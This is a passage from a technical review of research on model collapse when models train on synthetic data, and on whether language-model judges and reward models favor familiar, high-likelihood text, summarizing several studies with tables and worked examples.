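Later generations of the model produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability. They also accumulated new errors, producing some text that the first model would almost never have produced, such as a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors in an answer about church architecture.

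This experiment can't separate the effects of chance from those of likelihood weighting. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so each successive model trained on text skewed toward sequences to which the previous model assigned high probability.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data on the internet add to old data rather than replacing them. In each generation, they trained new models from scratch on short children's stories. They compared replacing the previous dataset with each model's stories against adding those stories to it, which kept the original stories in the training data. The table gives the loss on held-out stories for a 9-million-parameter model.

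| Sampling temperature | First model | Fourth model, data kept | Fourth model, data replaced | Tenth model, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

A loss of 1.82 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 16%. By the fourth generation with replaced data, that probability had fallen to 9% at temperature 1.0 and to 0.3% at temperature 0.3. Since only the temperature differs between the rows, this is good evidence that a likelihood weight speeds up the damage, although it comes from one very small model.

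Keeping the data prevented the damage at both temperatures. Having more text to train on wasn't the main reason. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead used an equally large set of purely synthetic stories, the fourth model's loss at temperature 1.0 was 2.18, well above 1.74. For linear regression, Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replace the old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value when data accumulate.

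Marchi and colleagues proved that a model can degenerate even when it is trained on a growing pool of data. This eventually happens at any sampling temperature other than 1, unless enough outside data is added in every round. Low temperatures concentrate the model on a few outputs, and high temperatures spread it evenly over many.

The two results are compatible. By the fourth generation, the original stories still made up a quarter of the pool. Suppose instead that a pool starts with 100 human solutions, one of which uses the rare approach, and that a model at T = 0.5 adds 900 more. The model will almost certainly add no new copies of that approach, whose share falls from 1% to 0.1%. The human example stays in the pool, but its share keeps shrinking as models add more solutions. If a fifth of each generation's training data were fresh human solutions, the share would never fall much below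 0.2%.

### What later work has settled

Later studies agree that models deteriorate when synthetic data replaces human data, and that keeping or adding human data slows or prevents this. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) found in simulations that training on the output of only the last few models delayed total collapse without preventing it, while training on the output of all past models made the deterioration level off. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task.

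Diversity can also rise by one measure while falling by another. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations, varied the temperature used to generate the training text, and measured every model with the same sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.7, every measure of diversity fell. At 1.0, the model lost rare words but used the remaining ones more evenly. A text of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer different words than before, but the chance that two randomly chosen words matched almost halved.

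Measuring only how often words match would have shown more diversity here, even though rare content was disappearing. However, Srivastava found the same pattern when fine-tuning on human text improved the model's predictions, so a smaller vocabulary isn't in itself a sign of damage.

### Selecting data with a narrow reference

Developers often filter synthetic data before training on it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the filter compares synthetic data with a small, unrepresentative set of real data. Its example is a hospital that can't share records with other hospitals and checks synthetic records against those of its own patients.

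In their mathematical model, each generation produces Gaussian data, and the filter keeps the samples closest to a fixed target. They proved that the spread of the data then shrinks toward zero even if all earlier data stay in the pool. They also simulated four other distributions for 200 generations. The table gives the final spread relative to the starting spread, across the four distributions and three sample sizes.

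| Data policy | No selection | Selection toward a fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Data accumulate | 0.95 to 1.04 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Data replaced | 0.03 to 2.23 | 0.00 |

Selection therefore removed most of the protection that accumulation gives. In the Gaussian simulations, larger samples slowed the loss under plain replacement but made almost no difference when a filter kept only the closest 5% of samples.

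Qiao and colleagues then trained image generators for ten generations. They divided real photographs among ten parties, giving each a skewed mixture of subjects, and selected a quarter of the generated images in each round. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better, and higher recall means more variety.

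| Selection method | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 |
| Closest to cluster centers | 102 | 0.40 |
| Closest to the average real image | 116 | 0.35 |
| Matching the covariance of real images | 115 | 0.47 |
| Remedy: one averaged reference | 85 | 0.57 |
| Remedy: separate references for each party | 71 | 0.58 |

All three ordinary filters covered less variety than random selection, though one had a slightly better FID. Filtering helped when each party's reference was representative. It also helped on photographs of faces, even with skewed references, probably because faces resemble one another.

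The remedy builds stand-ins for the parties' data without exchanging the raw images. One version combines the stand-ins into a single average distribution. The other scores each candidate image against every party's stand-in and gives less credit for suiting a party that is already well served. Both versions did clearly better than random selection.

Their test on text was much smaller. They trained Llama-2-7B repeatedly on news summaries and filtered its output by word overlap with articles on technology. On other topics, this filtering did worse than random selection. They did not test the remedy on text.

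None of these filters used the model's own likelihood, but in the Gaussian case, the samples closest to the target are also the most likely ones if the target is the model's own average. Keeping the most likely half of the samples from a one-dimensional Gaussian cuts its variance to 14% of the original in one round, and to 0.3% after three rounds if each round's data replaces the last. A filter with an outside target at least moves the model toward real data, though only a narrow range of it, while a filter based on likelihood reinforces outputs that were already likely.

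### Outside checks and the model's own confidence

Whether selecting synthetic data causes collapse depends on the selection rule. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), choosing synthetic images for both quality and variety improved image generators, whether the new images replaced the old data or were added to a pool from which the training set was drawn. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that, for linear regression, the short-term benefit of an outside verifier depends on the amount of synthetic data, the verifier's bias and how strictly it selects.

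None of these experiments compares an outside verifier with the model's own confidence in the same language model, but a calculation shows what to expect. In the earlier example, a common correct path has probability 0.30 and a rare correct path has 0.01. If the remaining 0.69 is on one wrong path, a perfect verifier rejects that path.

| Selection rule | Rare path's share of training data | Chance that 100 selected solutions miss it |
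|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Outside checker | 3.2% | 4% |
| Weight by own probability | 0.02% | 98% |
| Checker, then weight by own probability | 0.1% | 89% |

The checker makes the rare path more common by removing the wrong solutions that compete with it. Weighting the correct solutions by likelihood reverses this benefit, even though no wrong solution gets through. Even with the checker, if each set of 100 solutions replaces the last, the rare path is lost by chance within ten generations roughly half the time.

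### Fine-tuning can also restore diversity

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) gives the best evidence against the view that training on examples always narrows a model. It measures how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divides the model's rate by the rate in human data. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as diverse as people's, and a higher ratio means they are less diverse.

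They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, the ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for all twelve combinations of model and survey. Fine-tuning on smaller datasets could move the ratio further from 1. The model whose ratio started closest to 1 saw it rise to 2.22 on one survey before it fell back.

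Skobelev and colleagues repeated the test on human-written solutions to coding problems, comparing the programs' structure instead of looking for exact matches. Two of the models started out less diverse than the human programmers and two more diverse, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios toward 1. They also proved that the gap between the two matching rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model, so a model that fits human data well enough must be about as diverse as that data.

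These results are strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does not inherently narrow or broaden a model. They don't conflict with model collapse, because the experiments used human-written data and only one round of training. Fine-tuning on text from a narrower model would move the new model toward that narrower range of outputs. The experiments also didn't weight the training by likelihood.

A ratio can be near 1 even when the model has stopped giving rare answers. If people give one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, a model that never gives the second answer has a ratio of 1.02.

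Some narrowing may also occur before any recursive training. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared three families of models with their training text. Even with plain sampling, the effective number of different continuations was 8% to 12% lower than in the training text. When the models always took the most likely token, it was 31% to 35% lower. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so these results may be weak evidence about whole solutions. The gap under plain sampling is small enough to fit Skobelev and colleagues' results, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

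### From text statistics to solution methods

Most of these studies measured words, prediction loss or the variety of images, and none tracked a correct but unusual method across generations. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) comes closer because it measured both correctness and diversity. Correctness rose over the generations while diversity fell, and adding fresh data slowed the fall but didn't stop it. However, it measured diversity by counting the edits needed to turn one output into another, which can't show whether the models lost methods or only ways of wording them. The coding experiment by Skobelev and colleagues compared program structure, which reflects method more closely than edit counts do, but it didn't test whether the models' programs were correct.

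A method may be harder to lose than a phrase because it can appear in many wordings. A neural network can also still give some probability to text missing from its training set. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the first tokens, for example, they recovered some solutions that training had suppressed.

However, a method that suits only one problem can disappear even when the corpus is large enough to preserve common words. The corpus may contain millions of sentences, but in each generation a developer may draw only 16 solutions per problem, and those will usually miss an approach that the model uses with probability 0.01. A general technique such as proof by induction is less likely to be lost because it can also appear in solutions to many other problems.

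## Whether language-model judges favor text they find likely

In the examples so far, an outside checker helped rare correct solutions survive because it never rejected one. Where no such checker exists, developers often use a language model as the judge. If that model prefers text it finds likely, its judgments can bring back the likelihood weight.

Most of the evidence comes from research on self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models. A model usually assigns its own text a higher probability than other text, so self-preference might result from a preference for likely text.

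### The perplexity hypothesis

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They measured likelihood with perplexity, which is one divided by the average probability per token. In the four-token example at the start, the fluent wrong path has a perplexity of about 1.2, and the correct path with one unusual step has about 2.

The data came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared two models' responses. Eight models from the collection judged the same pairs. A judge's self-preference score was how often it agreed with people who preferred its own response, minus how often it agreed with people who preferred the other response. GPT-4's rates were 94.5% and 42.5%, and its score of 52 percentage points was the highest of the eight.

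This score can be high even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 90% of pairs, and the person and the judge each identify the better response 90% of the time, independently. The judge agrees with the person on 89% of the pairs where the person preferred GPT-4's response, but on only 50% of the others, because the person chose the worse response in half of those. The difference gives a judge with no self-preference a score of 39 points.

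Wataoka and colleagues next grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Because likely text may also be better, they compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six judges in this test favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, as did several Llama models added later. For four of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the responses was the judge's own. The researchers concluded that judges favor their own text because it is familiar.

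This result suggested the hypothesis but does not prove it. GPT-4 had the highest self-preference score but was not in the perplexity test, because its token probabilities were unavailable. Perplexity also can't fully explain self-preference. One of the judges that strongly favored low perplexity, oasst-pythia-12b, had a slightly negative self-preference score even though it assigned higher likelihood to its own responses than to other models' responses.

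### Judges from the same family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct later test. It used four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no model judged its own outputs. Every judge compared every pair of families on 194 open-ended prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments in total.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 16 points more support than it gave the other families' responses, while the Yi judge showed almost no such difference. But Qwen's responses were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so these results could reflect quality as well as bias. To separate the two, Awuni and colleagues compared how much support different judges gave to the same family's responses. Qwen's and Yi's responses each received 7.6 points more from their own family's judge than from the other judges, and the average across the four families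 was 6.7 points.

Judges also gave higher probabilities to the tokens in responses from their own family, averaging about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for responses from other families. Belonging to the judge's family raised a response's odds of winning by about 35% in a regression that controlled for quality, style and length. Adding the difference in likelihood between the two responses to the regression reduced this to about 12%, which was still statistically significant. Measured in log-odds, the family effect fell by 61%.

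Likelihood also predicted the verdict directly, with a response's odds of winning rising by about 15% for each standard deviation of advantage in likelihood. This is good evidence that judges' verdicts correlate with likelihood on open-ended prompts, but it doesn't show that likelihood causes them. The regression controlled for each family's average quality but not for the quality of individual responses, so the likelier response could also have been the better answer to that prompt. The likelihood measure also covered only the first 400 characters of each response.

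The order of the two responses influenced the verdicts at least as strongly. Swapping it changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Awuni and colleagues counted these as ties, which protects the results from order effects but also hides any family preference in those pairs.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a weaker link between likelihood and verdicts. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also favored English answers over Chinese ones even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

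*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list. When the selections were unlabeled, judges showed no preference for their own. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had made it. The lack of preference without labels fits the view that ordinary self-preference depends on wording, though wording includes much more than likelihood. The effect of the labels shows that some self-preference doesn't depend on the text.

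### Self-preference among familiar outputs

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges for yes-or-no verdicts on specific criteria. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the judge read a program and decided whether it would pass a given test. Running the program gives the true result, so they took only the failed tests and measured how often the judge marked them as passed. They divided this rate for the judge's own programs by the average rate for programs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

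As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed and 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of about 20. Ten of the twelve judges had ratios between about 0.8 and 2.2. Part of GPT-5's ratio comes from errors that are hard for any judge to find. A majority vote of five judges, one of them GPT-5, also passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models.

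To test the role of perplexity, Pombal and colleagues used nine open models as judges and sorted the outputs each one judged into four equal groups by perplexity. The table gives the self-preference ratio in the lowest-perplexity group, where all the text is predictable to the judge.

| Benchmark | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
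| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

On code, judges still favored their own outputs over other outputs in the same group. The effect was very small on HealthBench and absent on IFEval. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios.

These results count against the claim that perplexity explains all self-preference, but the control is rough. Pombal and colleagues did not match outputs one by one, so a judge's own outputs could still have lower perplexity than the others in the same group.

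They also asked the judges whether each output was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. This difference doesn't rule out likelihood as the cause, because a model may recognize its own text partly by how predictable it is.

### What a baseline removes

Another way to separate self-preference from quality is to subtract a more neutral judgment. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had three strong models from other families vote on each pair of responses and called the result the gold judgment. They score a judge's self-preference as the win rate it gives its own responses minus the win rate those responses receive in the gold judgments.

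The correction can reverse the conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own responses a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen's responses 50.0%. These figures suggest that Qwen favors itself, but its responses won 54.5% of the time under the gold judgments, so it slightly underrated them. The gold judgments agreed with human ones on 74% of 100 pairs from another comparison, so they are a useful but imperfect reference.

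Chen, Wang and colleagues also came close to a controlled test of wording. They had another model rewrite both responses in the same style, with nearly the same content. With an "attractive" style, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70-billion-parameter version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. This is good evidence that wording causes much of the smaller model's self-preference. Rewriting probably brought the two responses closer in likelihood, but it also changed other features of style.

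Earlier studies measured how often a judge chose its own wrong or inferior answer over a better one. But a judge that can't solve a problem may also be bad at comparing answers to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the comparison after replacing the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. They counted only the preference beyond this baseline as self-preference.

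The table shows four of their results. The numbers are the average probability (%) that the judge gave to the wrong answer. The middle column follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Judge and dataset | Its own wrong answer | Other models' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 30.6 | 35.7 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
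| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |

Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. About half of the results remained statistically significant. The 89.6% figure matches a simple average of the reductions in self-preference across 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the results on news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. Counting those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

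The average hides large differences between models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the largest Qwen and Llama models kept a clear preference for their own wrong answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models, but their score averages over all responses. That score could be low for a large model that is rarely wrong but still prefers its own answer when it is.

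Neither baseline can rule out a preference for likely text, because both subtract any preference that extends to other models' outputs. Suppose a judge gives every familiar-looking wrong answer a 60% chance of being the better one, whichever model wrote it. In the test by Roytburg and colleagues, its own wrong answer and another model's equally familiar one would both get 60%, so the measured self-preference would be zero despite the judge's typicality bias. Similarly, if the three gold models share the judge's preference for familiar text, subtracting their votes cancels it.

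The 89.6% figure is therefore compatible with the perplexity hypothesis, which predicts that judges treat equally familiar text alike, regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues support their explanation with the finding that the judge's votes were about as uncertain for its own answers as for the replacements. This shows that the question matters more than the author, but it does not explain why the judge chose one answer over the other.

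### When a verifier improves the answers

A judge's preference between two chat responses may be weak evidence of how well it checks reasoning. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied how well models check answers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One model, the solver, answered a problem, and another, the verifier, reasoned about the response and marked it correct or incorrect. The nine benchmarks covered logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, two levels of mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge.

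Their main measure is verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If the solver's accuracy is a, and the verifier accepts a share T of correct solutions and a share F of wrong ones, the gain is

aT / [aT + (1 − a)F] − a.

Two verifiers with the same accuracy can have very different gains. The table assumes a solver that is right half the time.

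| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 30% | 80% | 75% | 25 points |
| Strict | 70% | 10% | 80% | 87.5% | 37.5 points |

Lu and colleagues interpret the gain as the improvement from sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one, which is exact only if all problems are equally hard. Suppose the solver is always right on one problem and right 10% of the time on another. The lenient verifier's gain, calculated across both problems together, is about 24 points. Sampling until it accepts would raise average accuracy by only 7.5 points, because most of the solutions it accepts on the hard problem are wrong. In experiments with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem, the measure was still a good predictor of which pairs would improve most.

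Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate verifiers overall. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families, but more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family.

One harmless reason that self-checking helps so little is that some models already correct the mistakes they can find while writing their solutions. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

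Lu and colleagues also compared models before and after reasoning post-training, which teaches a model to solve problems through long reasoning. Afterward, the Qwen models rejected fewer correct solutions but accepted more of their own wrong ones. The gain from self-checking fell as a result, while the gain from checking other model families' solutions rose. But post-training improves the solver as well as the verifier, so the solver's remaining mistakes are probably harder to find. This could raise false acceptance even if the verifier's bias stayed the same.

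### Similarity is different from likelihood

To test whether verifiers favor solutions like their own, Lu and colleagues converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. They measured how similar two models' embeddings were across all problems. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. When the solver and verifier came from different model families, the gain from verification also fell as similarity rose.

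This pattern supports choosing a verifier that differs from the solver, but shared mistakes could produce it without any preference for familiar text. If two models have learned the same falsehood, they will write similar wrong solutions, and each will accept the other's solution because both reach the same conclusion.

A verifier may assign high likelihood to a solution because the solver writes like the verifier, or because the text is easy for any model to predict. Likelihood doesn't separate these two causes, so the researchers preferred embeddings. Most verifiers, regardless of model family, assigned higher likelihood to Llama 3's short, conventional solutions than to DeepSeek's long solutions, which changed direction along the way.

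Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis using likelihood, from which they subtracted each solver's average across all verifiers. Higher adjusted likelihood still went with more false acceptance, both within and across families. It also went with lower gains across families but very slightly higher gains within them, so three of the four trends match the embedding analysis.

Subtracting the solver's average makes sense for studying similarity, but it removes much of the evidence about typicality bias. If every verifier is too lenient toward short, conventional solutions, the subtraction removes that shared leniency. The analysis can therefore show that a verifier is more lenient toward solvers whose text it assigns unusually high probability, but not whether verifiers in general favor conventional reasoning.

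### Wrong reasoning accepted, unusual reasoning rejected

A judge can accept fluent wrong reasoning or reject unusual correct reasoning, and a single accuracy figure combines the two errors. In the earlier problem, a common correct path has probability 0.30, a rare correct path has probability 0.01, and all other answers are wrong. One judge might accept every correct solution and 30% of the wrong ones, while another might always reject the rare correct path but make no other mistakes.

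| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong share of accepted solutions | Rare path's share of accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 30% of wrong solutions | 79% | 40% | 1.9% |
| Rejects only the rare path | 99% | 0% | 0% |

The second judge is far more accurate, but training on the solutions it accepts would remove the rare path, while the first judge nearly doubles that path's share. The second judge also has higher verifier gain. A verifier that accepts no wrong solutions has the highest possible gain even if it rejects most correct ones, because the measure counts only accepted solutions.

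There is much more evidence on the first error. Pombal and colleagues counted only failures that judges wrongly passed, and Roytburg and colleagues looked at how judges treated inferior answers. Lu and colleagues measured how often verifiers rejected correct solutions, and found larger models did so less often. This is encouraging, but they did not separate common methods from unusual ones. If 1% of correct solutions use an unusual method, rejecting all of them raises the overall rejection rate by at most one percentage point.

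Lu and colleagues cite work by Yu, Li and Wang in which verifiers eliminated valid reasoning paths during a search for solutions. This shows that the second error occurs, but a verifier can reject a valid path because the problem is hard or the explanation is unclear, even if the method is standard.

To test whether judges favor text they find likely, proofs would work better than problems with a final answer. When a problem has a numerical answer, a judge can solve it in the usual way and compare results, so it may accept an unusual solution without following the argument. With a proof, the conclusion is known in advance, so the judge has to assess the steps. Rejection rates from answer-based benchmarks may therefore understate how often judges reject unusual proofs.

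Language-model judges may also make different errors on proofs than on other text. Awuni and colleagues cite QEDBench, a study by Gonzalez and colleagues of automated grading for university-level proofs, as evidence of this. But a gap between automated and human grades could come from accepting flawed proofs or from rejecting valid ones, and a high rejection rate would not by itself show that judges reject proofs for using unusual methods.

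None of these studies directly measures how often judges reject valid but unusual methods. A test of this would give a judge several correct proofs of the same theorem, some using common methods and some using rare ones, and compare how often it rejects each kind. Each method would need versions in both plain and awkward prose, to separate the effect of an unusual method from that of unusual wording. The Lean proofs that He, Fried and Welleck ranked by probability would be a good starting point, because they are known to be correct.

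## What training does to a judge's preferences

Developers often train a policy using a reward model as the judge. The reward model learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. If people favor familiar text even when it is no better, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will also score that text higher.

### How a preference for likely text reaches the policy

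Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model this typicality bias by writing the reward for a response y as

true quality of y + α × log π(y),

where π(y) is the reference model's probability for y and α is the strength of the bias. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is then proportional to

π(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of y / β).

The exponent is the same as for a pure log-likelihood reward, except that α replaces 1. The second factor is constant across equally good responses, so training sharpens the reference distribution among them. A less likely response can gain on a more likely one only if its quality advantage exceeds α times the gap in log-probability.

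To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues needed pairs in which one response was more typical but not more correct. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each response's average log-probability per token under a large base model. Using these values, a logistic regression predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other response in its pair had about a 59% chance of the higher rating.

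Two responses with the same correctness rating can still differ in quality. The likelier one may be clearer or more complete, in which case part of α measures real quality. Matching on these ratings could also hide bias against unusual reasoning. If a rater marks an unusual correct solution as wrong, the method compares it with solutions that really are wrong, and the estimate leaves out the rater's most serious mistake.

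In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was also the more likely one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of bias, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings. In one dataset, GPT-4 supplied the ratings instead of people.

The regression estimated α using the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total, so for responses of L tokens the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βL). The common and rare correct paths from earlier have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01, a ratio of 30. If both solutions have 200 tokens and β is 0.1, the estimate of 0.57 for α gives an exponent of only 1.03, which raises the ratio to 33. A much weaker penalty, β = 0.005, would raise it to about 210. Without the correction for length, the exponent at β = 0.1 would be 6.7 and the ratio would rise to about 8 billion.

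If raters respond to the average, a single unusual step in a long solution barely lowers the reward. Replacing one token of probability 0.8 with one of probability 0.1 lowers the reward of a 200-token solution by about 0.006. An unusual style throughout lowers it far more. A difference of one standard deviation in HelpSteer lowers the reward by 0.35, which at β = 0.1 makes the response about 33 times less likely relative to its typical alternative. This kind of bias therefore penalizes solutions in unfamiliar prose more than conventional-looking solutions with one unusual idea.

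Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found that trained models can still produce much of the variety they seem to have lost. One model gave the same joke all five times it was asked for a joke about cars, but gave five different jokes when asked for several with their probabilities. Across poems, stories and jokes, this kind of prompt made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request did.

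### Writers and judges at each stage of training

A model that learns to write more predictably might also learn to prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Both families have a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on ranked pairs of responses without a separate reward model. OLMo-2 also has a final version trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

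Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable the stories were by their surprise, the average negative log-probability per token under the other family's base model. They included the writing prompt in the calculation because, without it, short stories looked unpredictable just because they were short.

Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers presented both stories and measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, averaging over both orders of the stories. A regression estimated how much a judge's probability of choosing a story changed with each unit of surprise, holding length fixed. Here the researchers computed surprise under the base model of the family that wrote the stories. In the table, a negative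 slope means the judge preferred the more predictable story. The last two columns show how often the judge preferred a story to the same words in random order.

| Model | Surprise of its stories, relative to base | Slope when asked which is better | Intact story preferred, "better" | Intact story preferred, "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
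| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | – | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

Training clearly made the writing more predictable. The drop in surprise came almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning, before the models trained on any preference pairs, so typicality bias in preference data can't be its main cause in these families. This fits evidence cited by Skobelev and colleagues that some models lose most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. Preference training still had an effect, since the DPO stories had lower surprise than the SFT stories under each family's fully trained model.

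The judges' preferences barely changed. OLMo-2's slope moved from −0.057 to −0.069 by the final stage, or about half a percentage point on an average pair. Zephyr's moved in the opposite direction. With only ten prompts, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% upper bound on growth in the preference for predictable stories was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model had a preference of about 2.5 points on an average pair, so the data can't rule out that training doubled it.

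The preference was also weaker than the one Zhang, Yu and colleagues found among human raters. When a choice is close to even, the human raters' α of 0.57 shifts its probability by about 14 percentage points per unit of surprise, compared with about 6 for OLMo-2's base model. The comparison is rough because the texts and the models used to score them differ.

After training, length had a larger effect on some judges. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judges favored longer stories more strongly than before, while OLMo-2's came to favor shorter ones.

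The scrambled stories were a competence check. A judge passed if it preferred the intact story at least 80% of the time. Every judge passed when asked which story was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed but every trained model failed. Most of the trained models tended to answer "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT model confidently chose the scrambled story 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", regardless of value. A developer who tried to protect unusual reasoning by asking such a judge to reward originality might end up rewarding nonsense.

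Another weakness of the main test is that each pair contained stories from two training stages, so a judge might choose the more predictable story because a better-trained model wrote it. Adjusting for stage moved the slopes of OLMo-2's trained judges close to zero. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore claim only that they did not detect the predicted change, and that any such change can't be much larger than their bound.

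They next tried to make pairs from one model that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking Zephyr for a story with a probability below 10% didn't make its stories less predictable. This doesn't contradict the results of Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who measured how much responses differed from one another. Raising the temperature to 1.3 did make the stories less predictable, but also less coherent. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries". The least predictable of the ordinary stories had similar problems. When the two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that prefers predictable text may therefore be right, unless the study has separately confirmed that the less predictable text is equally good.

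The study also provides little evidence about reasoning. It used short fiction, and most judges did little better than chance at noticing when a story answered the wrong prompt, so they may not have been checking content closely. None of the training stages was designed to teach judging, so the results don't show what happens when developers train a model's verdicts directly. They do suggest that a model can learn to write predictably without much change in its verdicts.

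### Models that supply their own judgments

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, had one model write several responses to a prompt and give each a written score out of five. It used these scores to build preference pairs for DPO, so the likelihood of a response had no direct role in the training signal. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) trained the judge instead. It created pairs in which one response was designed to be worse, had the model write out its reasoning and a verdict for each pair, and trained the model on the judgments that picked the intended winner.

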